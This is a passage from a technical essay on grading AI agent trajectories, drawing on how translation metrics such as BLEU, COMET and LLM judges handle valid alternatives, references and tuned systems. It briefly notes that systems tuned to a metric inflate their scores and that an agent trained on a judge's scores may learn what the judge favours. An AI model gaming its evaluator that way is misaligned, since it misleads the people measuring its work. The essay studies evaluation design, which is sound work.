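| GUI-Libra-7B and GPT-5-mini | Reversed | No | Familiar training data, second model, recovery |

In all three reversals, the offline winner had trained on demonstrations from the same source as the test, and the live winner was a commercial model from another developer. Systran lost to the statistical translation systems on BLEU in much the same way. The scores alone are consistent with two explanations. The fine-tuned agents may have picked up the demonstrators' habits, so that the offline test scored their rivals too low, or they may have learned real skills that were more useful in the offline tasks than in the live ones.

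Gan, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Guides That Cause Actions*, built an offline test of 541 web tasks from successful runs on WebArena, a set of self-hosted websites. They chose offline grading because live environments and judge models drift, so the same model rarely gets the same score twice. Their fine-tuned models, with only 4 and 9 billion parameters, beat GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.5 Flash on every offline measure. This matches the pattern of the offline results in the three reversals, but the study includes no live comparison that could show a reversal. It would therefore be risky to conclude that the small models are better web agents before running all of the models on the live sites.

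## Whether more references solve the problem

Collecting more references reduces under-credit for valid alternatives, but some ways of combining them also give marks to runs that no reference would justify. BLEU accepts any number of reference translations per sentence, though most test sets have only one because every extra translation costs money. Agent developers have tried similar remedies, such as accepting several actions at each step or storing several complete paths.

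### How BLEU combines references

With references $r_1,\dots,r_J$, BLEU credits an n-gram $g$ up to the largest number of times it occurs in any one of them:

$$\min\big(\text{count of }g\text{ in output},\ \max_j\,\text{count of }g\text{ in }r_j\big)$$

The brevity penalty uses the reference whose length is closest to the output's. The rest of the calculation stays the same, and the matches can come from different references.

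Two of the airport translations, "Israel is in charge of the security at this airport" and "Israel is responsible for the airport's security", can serve as references. The version with "responsible for safety work at this airport" scored 28.3 against one and 29.1 against the other. With the shorter reference used for the brevity penalty, it scores 52.5 against both together, because it matches the beginning of one and the end of the other. That seems fair, since the translation is good.

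But pooling the references also helps the clumsy sentence "Israel is in charge of the airport's security at this airport," which mentions the airport twice, once in each reference's wording. Its score rises from 67.0 against the "in charge of" reference to 82.0 against both, well above the good translation's score. Clipping removes credit for one repeated word, but almost every longer run of words still matches one of the references.

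Earlier studies found that BLEU agreed better with human judges as the number of references grew, but Freitag and colleagues found little benefit from extra references in the 2019 English-to-German contest. They had four references for each sentence: the official translation, a second they had commissioned, and a paraphrase of each.

| Reference set | Kendall's $\tau$ with human ranking |
|---|---|
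| Official translation | 0.72 |
| Additional translation | 0.76 |
| Both translations | 0.75 |
| Paraphrase of the official translation | 0.79 |
| Paraphrase of the additional translation | 0.77 |
| Both paraphrases | 0.79 |
| All four | 0.75 |

All four references together did slightly worse than one paraphrase. The difference of 0.04 is small, corresponding to about five of the 231 pairs of systems, but a team that paid for four references would expect an improvement.

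The two ordinary translations add little to each other because their translators made similar choices. Freitag and colleagues measured how far each reference departed from the word order of the English source. The average displacement was 5.17 and 5.27 for the two translations, compared with 6.43 and 6.88 for the paraphrases. A second translator who follows the source phrase by phrase supplies some new synonyms but rarely a new sentence structure, so a system that restructures the sentence still loses marks.

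Adding the paraphrases to the pool doesn't remove this bias, because they match few of a system's n-grams and the ordinary translations already contain most of the ones they match. The pooled score still depends mainly on how literally a system translates. Replacing the ordinary translations with paraphrases helps more.

Agents' reference paths can have the same problem. Five demonstrations by people who all use menus will cover several menus but no keyboard shortcuts.

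### Paraphrases, weights and networks

Since linguists are expensive, Bawden, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *A Study in Improving BLEU Reference Coverage with Diverse Automatic Paraphrasing*, used software to write the extra references. If the only reference is "This did not bother anybody", "Nobody was bothered by this" gets a low BLEU score, which adding a paraphrase as a second reference might raise. They trained models on about 20 million English sentences and tried several ways of making the paraphrases differ in vocabulary and structure.

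They tested the paraphrases on all the into-English tasks of the 2019 contest. Adding five paraphrases raised BLEU's correlation with human ratings of whole systems by about 0.02 on average, and using 10 or 20 brought no further improvement. The best metrics in the contest beat BLEU by 0.079 on the same measure.

Better paraphrases might have helped more, so two native speakers wrote five for each of 500 sentences, making them as different as they could. Bawden and colleagues then found that, for pairs of translations of the same sentence, using these paraphrases corrected BLEU's ordering in 8.30% of pairs but reversed a correct ordering in 6.46%. Accurate references can cause such errors because BLEU gives credit for matching fragments. A bad translation may contain a phrase that is right in one paraphrase but wrong where the system put it.

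A different approach is to collect references of mixed quality and weight them. Galley, Brockett and colleagues (2015), in *ΔBLEU*, did this for conversation, where the range of acceptable replies is even wider than in translation. They searched 29 million Twitter exchanges for up to 15 replies that might suit each test message. Five people rated each reply, and the researchers converted the ratings to weights $w_j$ from −1 to +1. Each n-gram in a system's reply then earns

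$$\max_{j:\,g\in r_j}\ w_j\cdot\min\big(\text{count of }g\text{ in output},\ \text{count of }g\text{ in }r_j\big)$$

In one example conversation, somebody says they were about to send a text, and two cousins got excited because they thought it was going to Rihanna. The other person says they can imagine the cousins' disappointment, and the system has to reply. One retrieved reference reply, "the weather in russia is very cool", received a weight of −0.7. A system that used the word "cool" would lose 0.7 unless a higher-weighted reference also contained it. The word "very" would still gain 0.8, because it also appears in a reference with a weight of 0.8.

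Adding the poorly rated replies as references raised ΔBLEU's Spearman correlation with human ratings from 0.405 to 0.484, but lowered ordinary BLEU's from 0.343, its best result, to 0.318. Galley and colleagues left translation to future work, so it is unclear whether the method would help there.

A grader for agents could use failed runs in the same way. If the $53 refund run had a negative weight, another agent that refunded $53 would lose marks for that call but still earn marks from the good reference for correct lookups. The failed run would not help the grader catch an agent that refunded $60.

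Dreyer and Marcu (2012), in *HyTER*, tried to cover nearly all the correct translations of a sentence. They built a tool that lets annotators encode exponentially many translations compactly as a network. For example, if a sentence has ten positions and the annotator lists eight interchangeable phrases for each, the 80 phrases produce a network of $8^{10}$ translations, just over a billion. A metric can then compare an output with the nearest complete translation in the network.

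Dreyer and Marcu found that naturally occurring sentences have billions of correct translations, and that their metric estimated the accuracy of both human and machine translations better than the alternatives. This is the most encouraging result here for using more references. The drawback is that somebody has to build a network of correct translations for every sentence. Bawden and colleagues report that a later attempt to build the networks automatically had mixed results, particularly with strong systems.

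### Several accepted actions per step

*OpenCUA* manually reviewed the 100 tasks in AgentNetBench, its offline desktop test, and added plausible alternatives to the recorded actions. A click counts if it falls inside a box around an accepted target, and typed text can differ slightly from the reference.

The annotated alternatives may leave out many valid actions. *COGENT* (Chi, Davies and colleagues, 2026), which used the test to study how well software can imitate human computer users, reports annotated alternatives for only 82 of 1,208 decisions (7%). It seems unlikely that the other 93% of desktop steps have only one sensible action each. On phones, Im and colleagues counted almost three sensible actions per step.

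Accepting alternative actions can greatly change how agents compare. Chi and colleagues tested COGENT, which they designed to behave like a person, against an ordinary computer-use agent running on the same model. On the 82 decisions with alternatives, each agent chose an acceptable action 50 times. Of those 50 choices, COGENT's matched the recorded human action 16 times and the ordinary agent's matched it 9 times. Grading against the recorded action alone would therefore have ranked COGENT higher, although both agents chose acceptable actions equally often. The sample is too small to establish that the agents differ in how often they match the human, but the example shows how this kind of grading can favor an agent for resembling the human rather than for choosing better actions.

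Listing alternative actions takes less work than recording every valid path. For MobiBench, Im and colleagues asked two language models to propose actions for each screen. Annotators removed bad suggestions and added missing ones, and a majority of three annotators decided the final list. For tasks taken from AndroidWorld, this required visiting 991 app pages, while Im and colleagues estimate that recording every valid path would have required about 6,533.

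They then compared the results for one GPT-4.1 agent:

| Grading method | All tasks | Tasks with crowded screens |
|---|---|---|
| Single recorded path | 16.2% | 29.2% |
| Several accepted actions per step | 34.0% | 47.9% |
| Human judges watching live runs | 32.3% | 17.4% |

Accepting several actions brings the overall success rate much closer to the one based on human judgement. Im and colleagues describe this as 94.72% agreement with human evaluators. However, that number comes from comparing the two overall success rates, which differ by about 5%, so it doesn't show that the two methods passed the same tasks. On the 16 tasks with crowded screens, the multi-action score is nearly three times the human one because, as described earlier, the test returns an agent to the short recorded route after each step. Underestimates on other tasks partly cancel this overestimate in the total.

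Accepting actions separately at each step also ignores whether they work together. Suppose a grader of the refund task accepts `refund_order` in place of `check_policy` because `refund_order` checks the policy itself. The agent calls it and gets credit. The grader then gives the agent a history in which only `check_policy` has run, so the agent calls `refund_order` again, this time in place of `issue_refund`, and gets credit again. Each call was sensible given the history, but together they would refund the customer twice.

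### Graphs that fix only the necessary order

An agent can take five independent steps in $5!=120$ orders. Storing each order as a separate path would be wasteful. A partial-order graph stores the five steps once and adds an arrow only where one step must come before another. Because these steps are independent, the graph has no arrows and accepts all 120 orders.

The refund reference needs some ordering constraints. Suppose the policy check needs the order record, the refund needs both the policy check and the customer lookup, and the email comes last. The agent may then call `get_user` before `get_order`, between `get_order` and `check_policy`, or after `check_policy`. A graph with these constraints accepts three of the 120 possible orderings. Exact match accepts only one of these three, and any-order match accepts all 120, including those in which the agent issues the refund before checking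 the policy.

*DynSTEER* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) generates such graphs automatically. A language model writes several plans for the task from its description and the available tools, without seeing a reference solution. Software discards plans that name nonexistent tools, contain circular dependencies or pass data of the wrong type. It then keeps each step, or "milestone", and each arrow that appears in a majority of the remaining plans. During grading, an action can complete a milestone only after the agent has completed everything that must come before it.

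Shi and colleagues compared these graphs with ones that experts had drawn for ToolSandbox, a benchmark of tool-using agents. The expert graphs included 84.0% of the tool operations in the generated graphs, and the generated graphs included 81.9% of those in the expert graphs. This is fairly good agreement, but a missing or unnecessary milestone can still change an agent's score. The comparison also doesn't measure how often the expert graphs reject valid runs.

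Majority voting handles differences in order better than differences in strategy. If three of five plans use `issue_refund` and two use `refund_order`, the graph requires `issue_refund`, so the valid three-call route fails. If two plans use `issue_refund`, two use `refund_order` and one files a damage claim, no method of payment has a majority. The graph then contains no refund, so an agent could complete every milestone without paying the customer. The milestone "the customer has received $35" would avoid both problems, but it describes a result instead of a tool call.

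Shi and colleagues also report that their method separates models more clearly than scoring whole trajectories does, with their measure of separation rising by 85% on ToolSandbox. But wider gaps between scores aren't necessarily more accurate. The method reversed the order of one of six pairs of models on ToolSandbox and two of six on a coding benchmark, and the experiment doesn't show which order was right. The method also stops a run after too many actions without a new milestone. This saves money when an agent is stuck, but it could cut off an agent on a valid route that the graph lacks.

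Graphs can also record alternative strategies as separate branches, as *ElderBench* does by merging phone demonstrations. It treats two screens as the same if their layout, text and components match. This is usually harmless, but two screens can look the same even if the customer has received a refund in one and not in the other. Merging those screens adds a route to the graph on which the agent refunds the customer twice.

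### Two refunds for one customer

The danger of combining references is easiest to see with two complete paths for the refund task:

- `get_user`, `get_order`, `check_policy`, `issue_refund`, `send_email`
- `find_order_by_email`, `refund_order`, `send_email`

Each path pays the customer $35. Suppose an agent follows the five-call path but also calls `refund_order` just before the email. If neither tool blocks a second refund, the customer gets $70. Every call the agent made appears in one of the references, with correct arguments.

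A grader could pool the two references, which together contain seven different calls, and accept any call found in either. Or it could compare the run with each complete path separately and keep the better score.

| | Five-call path | Three-call path | Both refunds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer receives | $35 | $35 | $70 |
| Pooled precision | 5/5 | 3/3 | 6/6 |
| Pooled recall | 5/7 | 3/7 | 6/7 |
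| Pooled F1 | 0.83 | 0.60 | 0.92 |
| Best F1 against one path | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.91 |
| Best exact match against one path | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Best in-order match against one path | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The run that pays the refund twice gets the highest pooled F1 of the three, because pooled recall counts the two refund calls as separate items and gives credit for both. The clumsy airport sentence benefited from BLEU's pooling in the same way. ΔBLEU's weights wouldn't fix this, because both refund calls come from good references.

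Scoring a run by its best match to any one complete path gives both valid routes full marks, but it scores the double refund lower only if the matching rule penalizes extra calls. In-order match allows extra calls, so it passes the double refund, which contains a complete five-call path plus one more call. F1 takes off only nine points, so the run would still pass at a threshold of 0.8. Requiring an exact match to one of the stored paths rejects the run, but the developer must then also store every harmless reordering. A graph for each strategy, with a rule against extra calls that change anything, would avoid that work.

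### Routes nobody recorded

All these methods require someone to have anticipated the agent's strategy. If the agent can also pay the $35 through the company's damage-claim tool, neither refund path covers that route, and reordering their steps won't produce it. Adding references reduces the false-rejection rate only for agents that use the added routes.

People who write reference solutions are likely to miss some of the best strategies. *OpenCUA* acknowledges that its annotators may not know the most effective way to do a computer task, such as using a shortcut or writing a script. An agent that renames 200 files with one line of code would then score lower than an agent that clicks through them as the annotators did. This could happen more often as agents improve.

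One solution is to collect the missing references from agents' own runs. When a run matches no reference, a reviewer checks whether it reached the goal and kept the constraints. If it did, the reviewer adds it to the set. The set then grows to cover the paths agents actually take, which is less work than trying to imagine every possible path.

Bawden and colleagues tried something similar in translation. They looked for word sequences that were missing from the reference but appeared in at least 75% of the better systems' outputs, then generated paraphrases that included them. Of their automatic methods, this one improved system ranking the most on average, by 0.025 compared with 0.024 for the next best, although its paraphrases were much less varied than those from other methods. It may have rewarded shared mistakes, since it raised BLEU scores more than human paraphrases did without a matching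 gain in accuracy. Agents can share mistakes too, so a reviewer shouldn't accept a route just because many agents take it.

Even if every added path is valid, growing the set can make a ranking worse. Suppose agents A and B both take the recorded route in 60% of their successful runs. In the other 40%, A uses a search box and B writes a script. A reviewer looks only at A's rejected runs and adds the search route:

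| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| True success | 70% | 80% |
| Score with the original reference | 42% | 48% |
| Score after adding A's search route | 70% | 48% |

With the original reference, both agents scored too low but ranked in the correct order. Adding a valid path made A's score accurate but put A, the worse agent, 22 points ahead. This could easily happen when a company builds its reference set from its own agent's runs and then tests a competitor's agent.

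To avoid this, a reviewer should examine rejected runs from every agent in the comparison and then rescore all of them. If the reviewer also adds B's script, the scores become 70% and 80%. When there are too many runs to review, the reviewer can randomly sample runs from each agent, though the samples may miss rare strategies.

A tester can also leave out an agent's own contributions when scoring it. Bawden and colleagues took a similar precaution. They randomly split the translation systems into two groups, used one to create the paraphrases and the other to test them, and repeated this ten times. In the example, A would lose credit for its search route and B for its script, which returns the scores to 42% and 48%. This restores the right order, but each agent loses marks for any valid route that only it uses.

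New agents are still at a disadvantage under either method, because the existing references came from earlier agents. Before comparing a new agent with old results, a tester has to review the new agent's rejected runs, add the valid ones to the reference set, and rescore the older agents' saved trajectories against the enlarged set.

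## Learned metrics and language models as judges

An agent may find a route that isn't in any of the grader's references, however many there are. A grader that could assess what each step achieves might still accept it. Translation researchers have tried to build such graders by training language models to predict human ratings, and agent developers now use general-purpose language models to grade trajectories.

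### How a learned metric works

A learned metric starts as a language model, and further training teaches it to turn a translation into a score. Each training example consists of a source text $s$, a system's output $h$, a reference $r$ and a human rating $y$. Training adjusts the model's parameters $\theta$ to bring its predictions closer to the ratings, for example by minimising

$$\sum_i \big(f_\theta(s_i,h_i,r_i)-y_i\big)^2$$

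The model has already learned from large amounts of text that "responsible for" and "in charge of" mean much the same thing, so it can score a paraphrase highly even when it shares no words with the reference, which BLEU can't do.

BLEURT, introduced by Google researchers in 2020, scores an output by encoding it together with the reference. COMET also uses the source text. It converts the source, output and reference each into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the text's meaning, and calculates the score from those. The 2022 version, COMET-22, was trained mainly on human ratings from the WMT contests of 2017 to 2019.

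MetricX-25 starts from Gemma 3 12B, a much larger model, and is trained on WMT ratings from 2015 to 2023 in two stages. The first stage uses overall quality ratings on a normalised scale. The second mixes overall ratings with error-based scores, which usually deduct one point for a minor error and five for a major one. The input specifies which kind of score to predict.

COMET and MetricX also have reference-free versions, which compare the output only with the source. COMET's is called COMETKiwi. These versions can't score a system higher for sharing the reference translator's habits, but they may still give higher scores to wording that resembles what raters liked in the training data.

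### Agreement with human ratings

*Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems* (Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues, 2025) compares dozens of automatic graders with human ratings. The main results cover 14 language pairs, with about 20 translation systems for each.

They measured agreement on whole systems by soft pairwise accuracy. For two systems, let $p_H$ be the p-value for the first being better according to the human scores, and $p_M$ the p-value according to the metric. The metric earns

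$$1-|p_H-p_M|$$

and the final figure is the average over all pairs of systems. A metric that is confident of a difference where the human scores show none loses about half a point on that pair. For individual segments, which were mostly paragraphs, they measured how often the metric and the human raters agreed on which of two translations of the same text was better, or on calling it a tie.

| Grader | Uses a reference? | Agreement on systems | Agreement on segments |
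|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | Yes | 0.770 | 0.543 |
| COMET-22 | Yes | 0.709 | 0.539 |
| MetricX-25 | Yes | 0.727 | 0.539 |
| MetricX-25 | No | 0.681 | 0.524 |
| COMETKiwi | No | 0.526 | 0.484 |
| TASER, a judge built on OpenAI's o3 | Yes | 0.846 | 0.549 |
| TASER | No | 0.833 | 0.499 |
| GPT-4.1 as a judge | No | 0.849 | 0.489 |

BLEU did better than COMET-22 and MetricX-25 on both measures. This surprised Lavie and colleagues, because trained metrics had led in recent years. They suggest that the test may be part of the reason, since its texts were longer and deliberately difficult and it covered more languages than before. COMETKiwi agreed with the human ranking of systems less well than a control metric that received only the translation (0.572).

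GPT-4.1 was best at ranking whole translation systems but did worse than BLEU on individual segments. Its errors on individual segments evidently averaged out over a test set. A developer ranking two agents over hundreds of tasks could therefore use a judge that is too unreliable to decide whether a single run was valid, provided its errors don't favour one of the agents.

By 2026, the best language models also led at the segment level. *Hy-MT3* (2026), Tencent's report on its translation models, reprints results for eight language pairs from that year's contest. The results include spBLEU, a version of BLEU that counts fragments of words.

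| Grader | Agreement on systems | Agreement on segments | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash as a judge | 0.924 | 0.736 | 0.830 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol as a judge | 0.920 | 0.735 | 0.828 |
| COMET-22 | 0.862 | 0.610 | 0.736 |
| spBLEU | 0.885 | 0.566 | 0.725 |
| A judge built on Llama 3.3 70B | 0.884 | 0.510 | 0.697 |

The 2026 contest used a different measure for segments, so its figures aren't comparable with those for 2025. The choice of model seems to matter more than the instructions. The judge built on Llama, an older model, scored below spBLEU. Tencent's judge, which gives Gemini 3.6 Flash a detailed rubric, averaged 0.832, only 0.002 more than the official entry that used the same model.

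### Systems tuned to the metric

COMET probably performed poorly in 2025 partly because developers now use learned metrics to improve their systems as well as to test them. A system may generate many candidate translations and output the one the metric scores highest, or its training may reward high scores. Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues (2025) warned in *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* that automatic scores might favour systems that choose among candidates this way.

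If ten candidates are equally good and the metric's errors on them are independent and normally distributed, choosing the highest-scoring candidate raises the score by an average of about 1.5 standard deviations of the error without improving the translation.

Lavie and colleagues repeated their comparison using only systems that were unlikely to have been tuned to a metric, mainly general-purpose language models and public translation services. COMET-22's agreement on systems rose from 0.709 to 0.770, and the reference-free MetricX-25's rose from 0.681 to 0.747. BLEU's barely changed, from 0.770 to 0.769, so COMET-22 only drew level with it. Tuning would explain why the metrics that developers tune to improved most, but it may not explain the whole improvement, because leaving out systems also changes how hard the remaining ones are to rank.

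Lavie and colleagues advise developers not to evaluate a system with any metric used in its training. The same advice makes sense for an agent trained on a judge's scores, since the agent may have learned which features of a trajectory the judge scores highly.

### Poor references and unfamiliar output

A poor reference can make a learned metric that uses it less accurate, though it affects BLEU more. In five of the 2025 language pairs, human raters ranked the reference translation above every system. In three others they ranked it well below the top, for example between 11th and 13th of 19 for English to Chinese. Agreement with the human ranking was lower on the pairs with poor references, by 0.151 for BLEU and 0.043 for COMET-22. Several language-model judges that used no reference did better on those three pairs than on the other five, by as much as 0.2, so the pairs weren't simply harder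 to grade. GPT-4.1, also without a reference, did slightly worse on them (by 0.030), which suggests that some of COMET-22's small loss had causes other than the poor references.

A tester who knows where a reference came from can decide how much to trust it. In its instructions for the 2026 contest, WMT (2026) labels each reference as a human translation, edited machine output or automatically generated text. Agent benchmarks could label their reference trajectories similarly, since a demonstration and a saved agent run probably have different biases.

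Learned metrics are also weak on kinds of output that were rare in their training data. In 2025, some translation systems wrote Serbian in the Latin alphabet when the task required Cyrillic. Lavie and colleagues tested how well each grader could identify catastrophic translations, those that a human rater had scored below 10 out of 100. For Serbian, the F1 scores were 86% for a second human rater, 73% for Claude 4, 42% for COMET-22 and 18% for BLEU. The automatic graders' scores are best cases, because the researchers chose the cut-off for each one that gave it the highest F1.

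Metrics also struggle in the opposite case, when nearly all the translations are good and there are few real errors to find. *North Small Translate* (2026), from the AI company Cohere, observes that on an easy test set, differences in scores from xCOMET, a later relative of COMET, reflect the metric's bias toward certain words more than actual errors. *In the Blind* (2026) compared MetricX, COMETKiwi and xCOMET with human preferences between individual translations and found that all three agreed with people only 56–58% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

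Valid alternative paths are often unusual. A model trained to predict ratings of past trajectories would have seen few examples of a new strategy, and might score it mostly on its resemblance to older, worse runs.

### Three ways to instruct a judge

Most LLM judges of trajectories aren't trained on ratings at all. The developer gives a general-purpose model the trajectory and some instructions, and asks for a verdict. The verdict on a valid alternative depends heavily on how the instructions treat the reference. In the refund example from earlier, three kinds of instruction would probably lead a competent judge to these verdicts:

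| | Reference as the standard | Reference as one example | Task and constraints only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question for the judge | Did the agent take these steps or close equivalents? | Here is one way to do the task. Did the agent also do it correctly? | Did the agent do the task and keep the rules? |
| `find_order_by_email` replaces `get_order` | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Valid three-call route | Fail, because the policy check is missing | Pass, if the judge knows that `refund_order` checks the policy | Pass, on the same condition |
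| Refund of $53 | Fail | Fail, because the example shows $35 | Fail only if the judge works out the amount from the policy |

A judge that treats the reference as the standard works like a more flexible matching rule. It accepts different names for the same step but still penalises a different strategy. This suits tasks that specify the path, such as those in the clinical benchmark by Chen and colleagues.

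A recorded path can't bias a judge that sees only the task and its constraints, but that judge also has no answer to check against, so it has to solve much of the task itself. The prompt can instead include the reference and tell the judge to treat it as one example of a solution. This gives the judge an answer without requiring the agent to copy the path, as long as the judge follows the instruction.

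### Fifty-four valid alternatives

*Agent Planning Benchmark* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested a judge that uses the reference as an example. The benchmark has 4,209 cases in which a model either writes a complete plan with a list of tool calls or proposes the next one to three actions. The benchmark never runs the plans.

The judge receives the reference solution, but its instructions call for "Solvability over Similarity". If a plan takes a fundamentally different approach from the reference, the judge must assess whether it would also work. It checks the goal, the constraints, the use of each tool and whether each step has the information it needs. A departure from the reference counts as a logical error only if it causes a real defect, such as using a result the agent hasn't obtained yet.

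Sun and colleagues compared five models in this role on the same 720 cases, which they had labelled by hand. They also tested Gemini 3 Pro without the reference. The last column below is calculated from the precision and recall they report.

| Judge | Agreement with humans | Correct plans rejected | Wrong plans accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 92.2% | 3% | 14% |
| Qwen3.5-397B-A17B | 89.6% | 8% | 14% |
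| GPT-5 | 88.6% | 13% | 9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, no reference | 80.8% | 10% | 31% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 78.6% | 10% | 37% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B-A22B | 75.1% | 22% | 29% |

Without the reference, Gemini 3 Pro rejected about 42 correct plans instead of 12 and accepted about 96 wrong ones instead of 44. A reference can therefore reduce false rejections when the judge treats it as an example, perhaps because it shows that the task is solvable and what a solution needs to contain.

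In 54 of the labelled cases, the plan was correct but differed from the reference. Gemini 3 Pro accepted 50 of these (92.6%). Because the sample is small, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 82% to 97%, so the judge could wrongly reject between about 3% and 18% of valid alternatives. A rate of 18% could easily reverse the ranking of two closely matched agents if one of them used alternative routes much more often.

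| Judge | Accepted, of 54 valid alternatives | Accepted, of 213 correct plans that followed the reference |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 96.3% | 90.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94.4% | 95.8% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 92.6% | 98.1% |

The three judges differ by only two plans on the alternatives, too few to rank them. Gemini 3 Pro rejected four plans in each group, so its rejection rate was about four times as high for alternatives. This could reflect a remaining preference for the reference, but it could also be chance, and GPT-5 showed the opposite pattern. A judge that accepted every plan would score 100% on the valid alternatives, so Claude Sonnet 4.5's high acceptance rate is less impressive given that it also accepted more than a third of the wrong plans.

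The researchers labelled the plans themselves and nobody ran them, so a "correct" plan is one the researchers thought would work. It may still fail when a tool returns something unexpected.

Judges' errors can change the gaps between models even when the judges are accurate overall. Each of the 12 models tested contributed 60 cases. By the human labels, GPT-5 led Gemini 3 Pro by 52 plans to 47, but with Gemini 3 Pro as judge, it led by only 51 to 49. Sun and colleagues find no significant sign that Gemini 3 Pro favours itself, because it overrated several other models by more. It underrated only GPT-5, though a difference of one plan means very little.

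The benchmark also includes a test in which Sun and colleagues add tools that look relevant but can't help with the task. They instruct the judge to fail any plan that uses one, regardless of whether the plan could solve the task. GPT-5's success rate on complete plans fell from 77.3% to 55.4% in this test, while Gemini 3 Pro's fell only from 77.2% to 69.9%.

But a plan that makes one useless lookup and gets everything else right is usually inefficient, not invalid. Some of GPT-5's drop may therefore come from valid plans that were marked as failures, and the rest may come from plans in which the useless tool replaced a step the task needed. The instruction was to fail both kinds of plan, so the scores can't be used to tell them apart.

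Similarity also affects the benchmark's partial marks. The rubric gives 0.8 to a complete plan that is almost perfect and "follows expert logic closely". A judge that applied this literally could give a lower mark to an equally good plan that had the same small flaw but used a different approach.

### Finished runs and failed runs

*AgentRewardBench* (2025) compared judges with expert labels on finished runs by web agents. The benchmarks' own rule-based checks tended to undercount successes, and no single model was the best judge on every benchmark. A language model can thus accept some valid runs that a rule would reject, but a judge that works well on one set of websites may not work as well on another.

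*Lightweight, Rubric-Guided Trajectory Evaluation for Production AI Agents* (Phan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents a more recent judge that works without a reference path. It receives the task, the trajectory and a rubric for judging whether the agent reached the goal, based its conclusions on evidence, used its tools properly and recovered from problems. To save money, software first marks suspicious steps and shortens the trajectory to 50,000 characters.

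They tested the software on 73 failed runs, 44 on general tasks and 29 on τ-bench's retail tasks. With GPT-5-mini as the judge, it found a fault in 43 of the general runs and 26 of the retail runs. Its rules alone, which look for patterns such as error messages, found faults in only 25 general runs and 9 retail runs. An agent may misread a customer's request at the start without ever triggering an error message, or trigger an error and recover from it a step later.

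Because every run in this test had failed, a judge that reported a fault in every trajectory would have scored 100%. The results show that the judge can detect failures, but not how often it rejects valid runs. Measuring that would require successful runs too, including some that succeeded by unusual routes. Shortening the trajectories could also lead the judge to reject such runs wrongly. The general trajectories averaged about 83,000 characters, so the software often had to cut a substantial part, and it might cut the result that shows why an unexpected step was safe.

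### Tests made by damaging a reference

Labelling trajectories by hand is expensive. *BabelJudge* (KC, 2026) avoids hand labelling by damaging a copy of a good reference and having the judge choose the better of the two. The test's software does the damage, so the right answer is already known.

For trajectories, KC defines nine kinds of damage:

- changing the value of an argument;
- replacing a tool's name with another from the same trajectory;
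- inserting a call to a tool that doesn't exist;
- removing a required argument;
- adding a meaningless argument;
- removing a step before the last one;
- changing the result that a tool returned;
- cutting the trajectory off halfway;
- adding repeated steps at the end.

KC's experiment used written answers instead of trajectories, with ten reference answers in each of four languages. The judge was a compressed version of Qwen2.5-7B, a small model, and it saw each pair of damaged and undamaged answers in both orders. It chose the undamaged answer 81.5% of the time in English and 66.0% in Swahili. When the order was reversed, it gave the same verdict on only 63% of the English pairs and 48% of the Swahili ones. Ten references per language are too few for precise estimates, as KC acknowledges, but a judge this inconsistent is clearly unsuitable for deciding single cases.

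Consistency is also not enough, because a judge could reject the same valid route on every run. Tencent found that its translation judge's scores for the same text had a standard deviation of 3.3 points over ten runs, compared with 15.6 points among ten human annotators. We would expect a smaller spread when comparing one judge with itself than when comparing ten people with each other.

A damage test can't detect whether a grader rejects valid alternatives. A grader that accepts only exact matches to the reference would still choose the original over every damaged copy and get a perfect score. In the refund example, the test could include the $53 refund but never the valid three-call route, because damaging the five-call reference can't produce that route.

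Some damaged copies may still be valid paths. Removing `get_user` from the refund reference, for example, can leave the valid shortcut described earlier. The test counts a preference for that shortcut as a mistake, so it can give higher scores to judges that favor the reference over valid alternatives. KC notes that real tool-calling benchmarks would need careful checks that the reference trajectories are correct. A tester would also have to check that each damaged copy is wrong.

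A fairer test would also apply the damage to alternative routes. For the refund task, the judge would separately grade four trajectories: the five-call and three-call routes, each once with a $35 refund and once with a $53 refund. A good judge passes both $35 runs and fails both $53 runs. A judge that only rewards the familiar route fails the three-call route with either refund, and one that is too lenient passes all four runs. Someone still has to find each alternative route and confirm that it works, but each route then provides a valid run and several damaged ones.

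## Grading the result and not the path

A developer can also stop comparing paths and check only the outcome. The argument for this assumes that the user wants a result, such as a $35 refund, and doesn't mind which tools the agent used, that many paths lead to that result, and that a program can check whether the agent achieved it. If so, comparing the agent's path to a reference can only add errors to the grade.

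The second premise matters less than it seems to. When a task has only one valid path, an outcome check loses nothing by ignoring the path, so the number of valid paths affects only how much a developer gains by switching to outcome checks. The argument is more likely to fail on the other two premises.

### What Anthropic and Google advise

In its January 2026 guide, Anthropic advises that it is often better to "grade what the agent produced, not the path it took". However, the guide's example for a coding agent requires calls to the tools for reading files, editing files and running tests, so an agent that fixed the file with a shell command would fail. Anthropic says the example is meant to show every type of grader, and that real coding tests typically rely on unit tests and a language model's rating of the code.

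In *The Anatomy of Harness Engineering*, Google engineers Mullen and Gunderman (2026) recommend a strict check, such as whether the agent ran the test suite, for simple tasks with one best solution. They warn that on complex tasks a model may take "an unexpected but entirely correct path", so developers should assess whether the agent's steps solved the problem safely instead of requiring a rigid tool sequence. Google's own Agent Development Kit, however, uses exact match by default.

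Even a simple task can have more than one valid solution. In Mullen and Gunderman's sample test, an agent is asked for the weather in Mountain View and fails if it doesn't call the web search tool. The test is meant to catch agents that answer from memory, but it would also fail one that used a dedicated weather service.

### Results that are hard to check

For some tasks, no program can decide whether the result is right. Anthropic's example is research reports, where experts may disagree about whether a report is comprehensive and the correct answer changes as the sources do. It suggests checking whether the sources are authoritative and support the claims, and whether the report includes certain key facts. The list of key facts is also a reference, but a much looser one than a list of steps.

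Programs that check results also contain errors. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) describes a bug in how seaborn, a Python charting package, handled missing values in two inputs. The test covered only the case where both inputs had missing values, so an incorrect fix passed.

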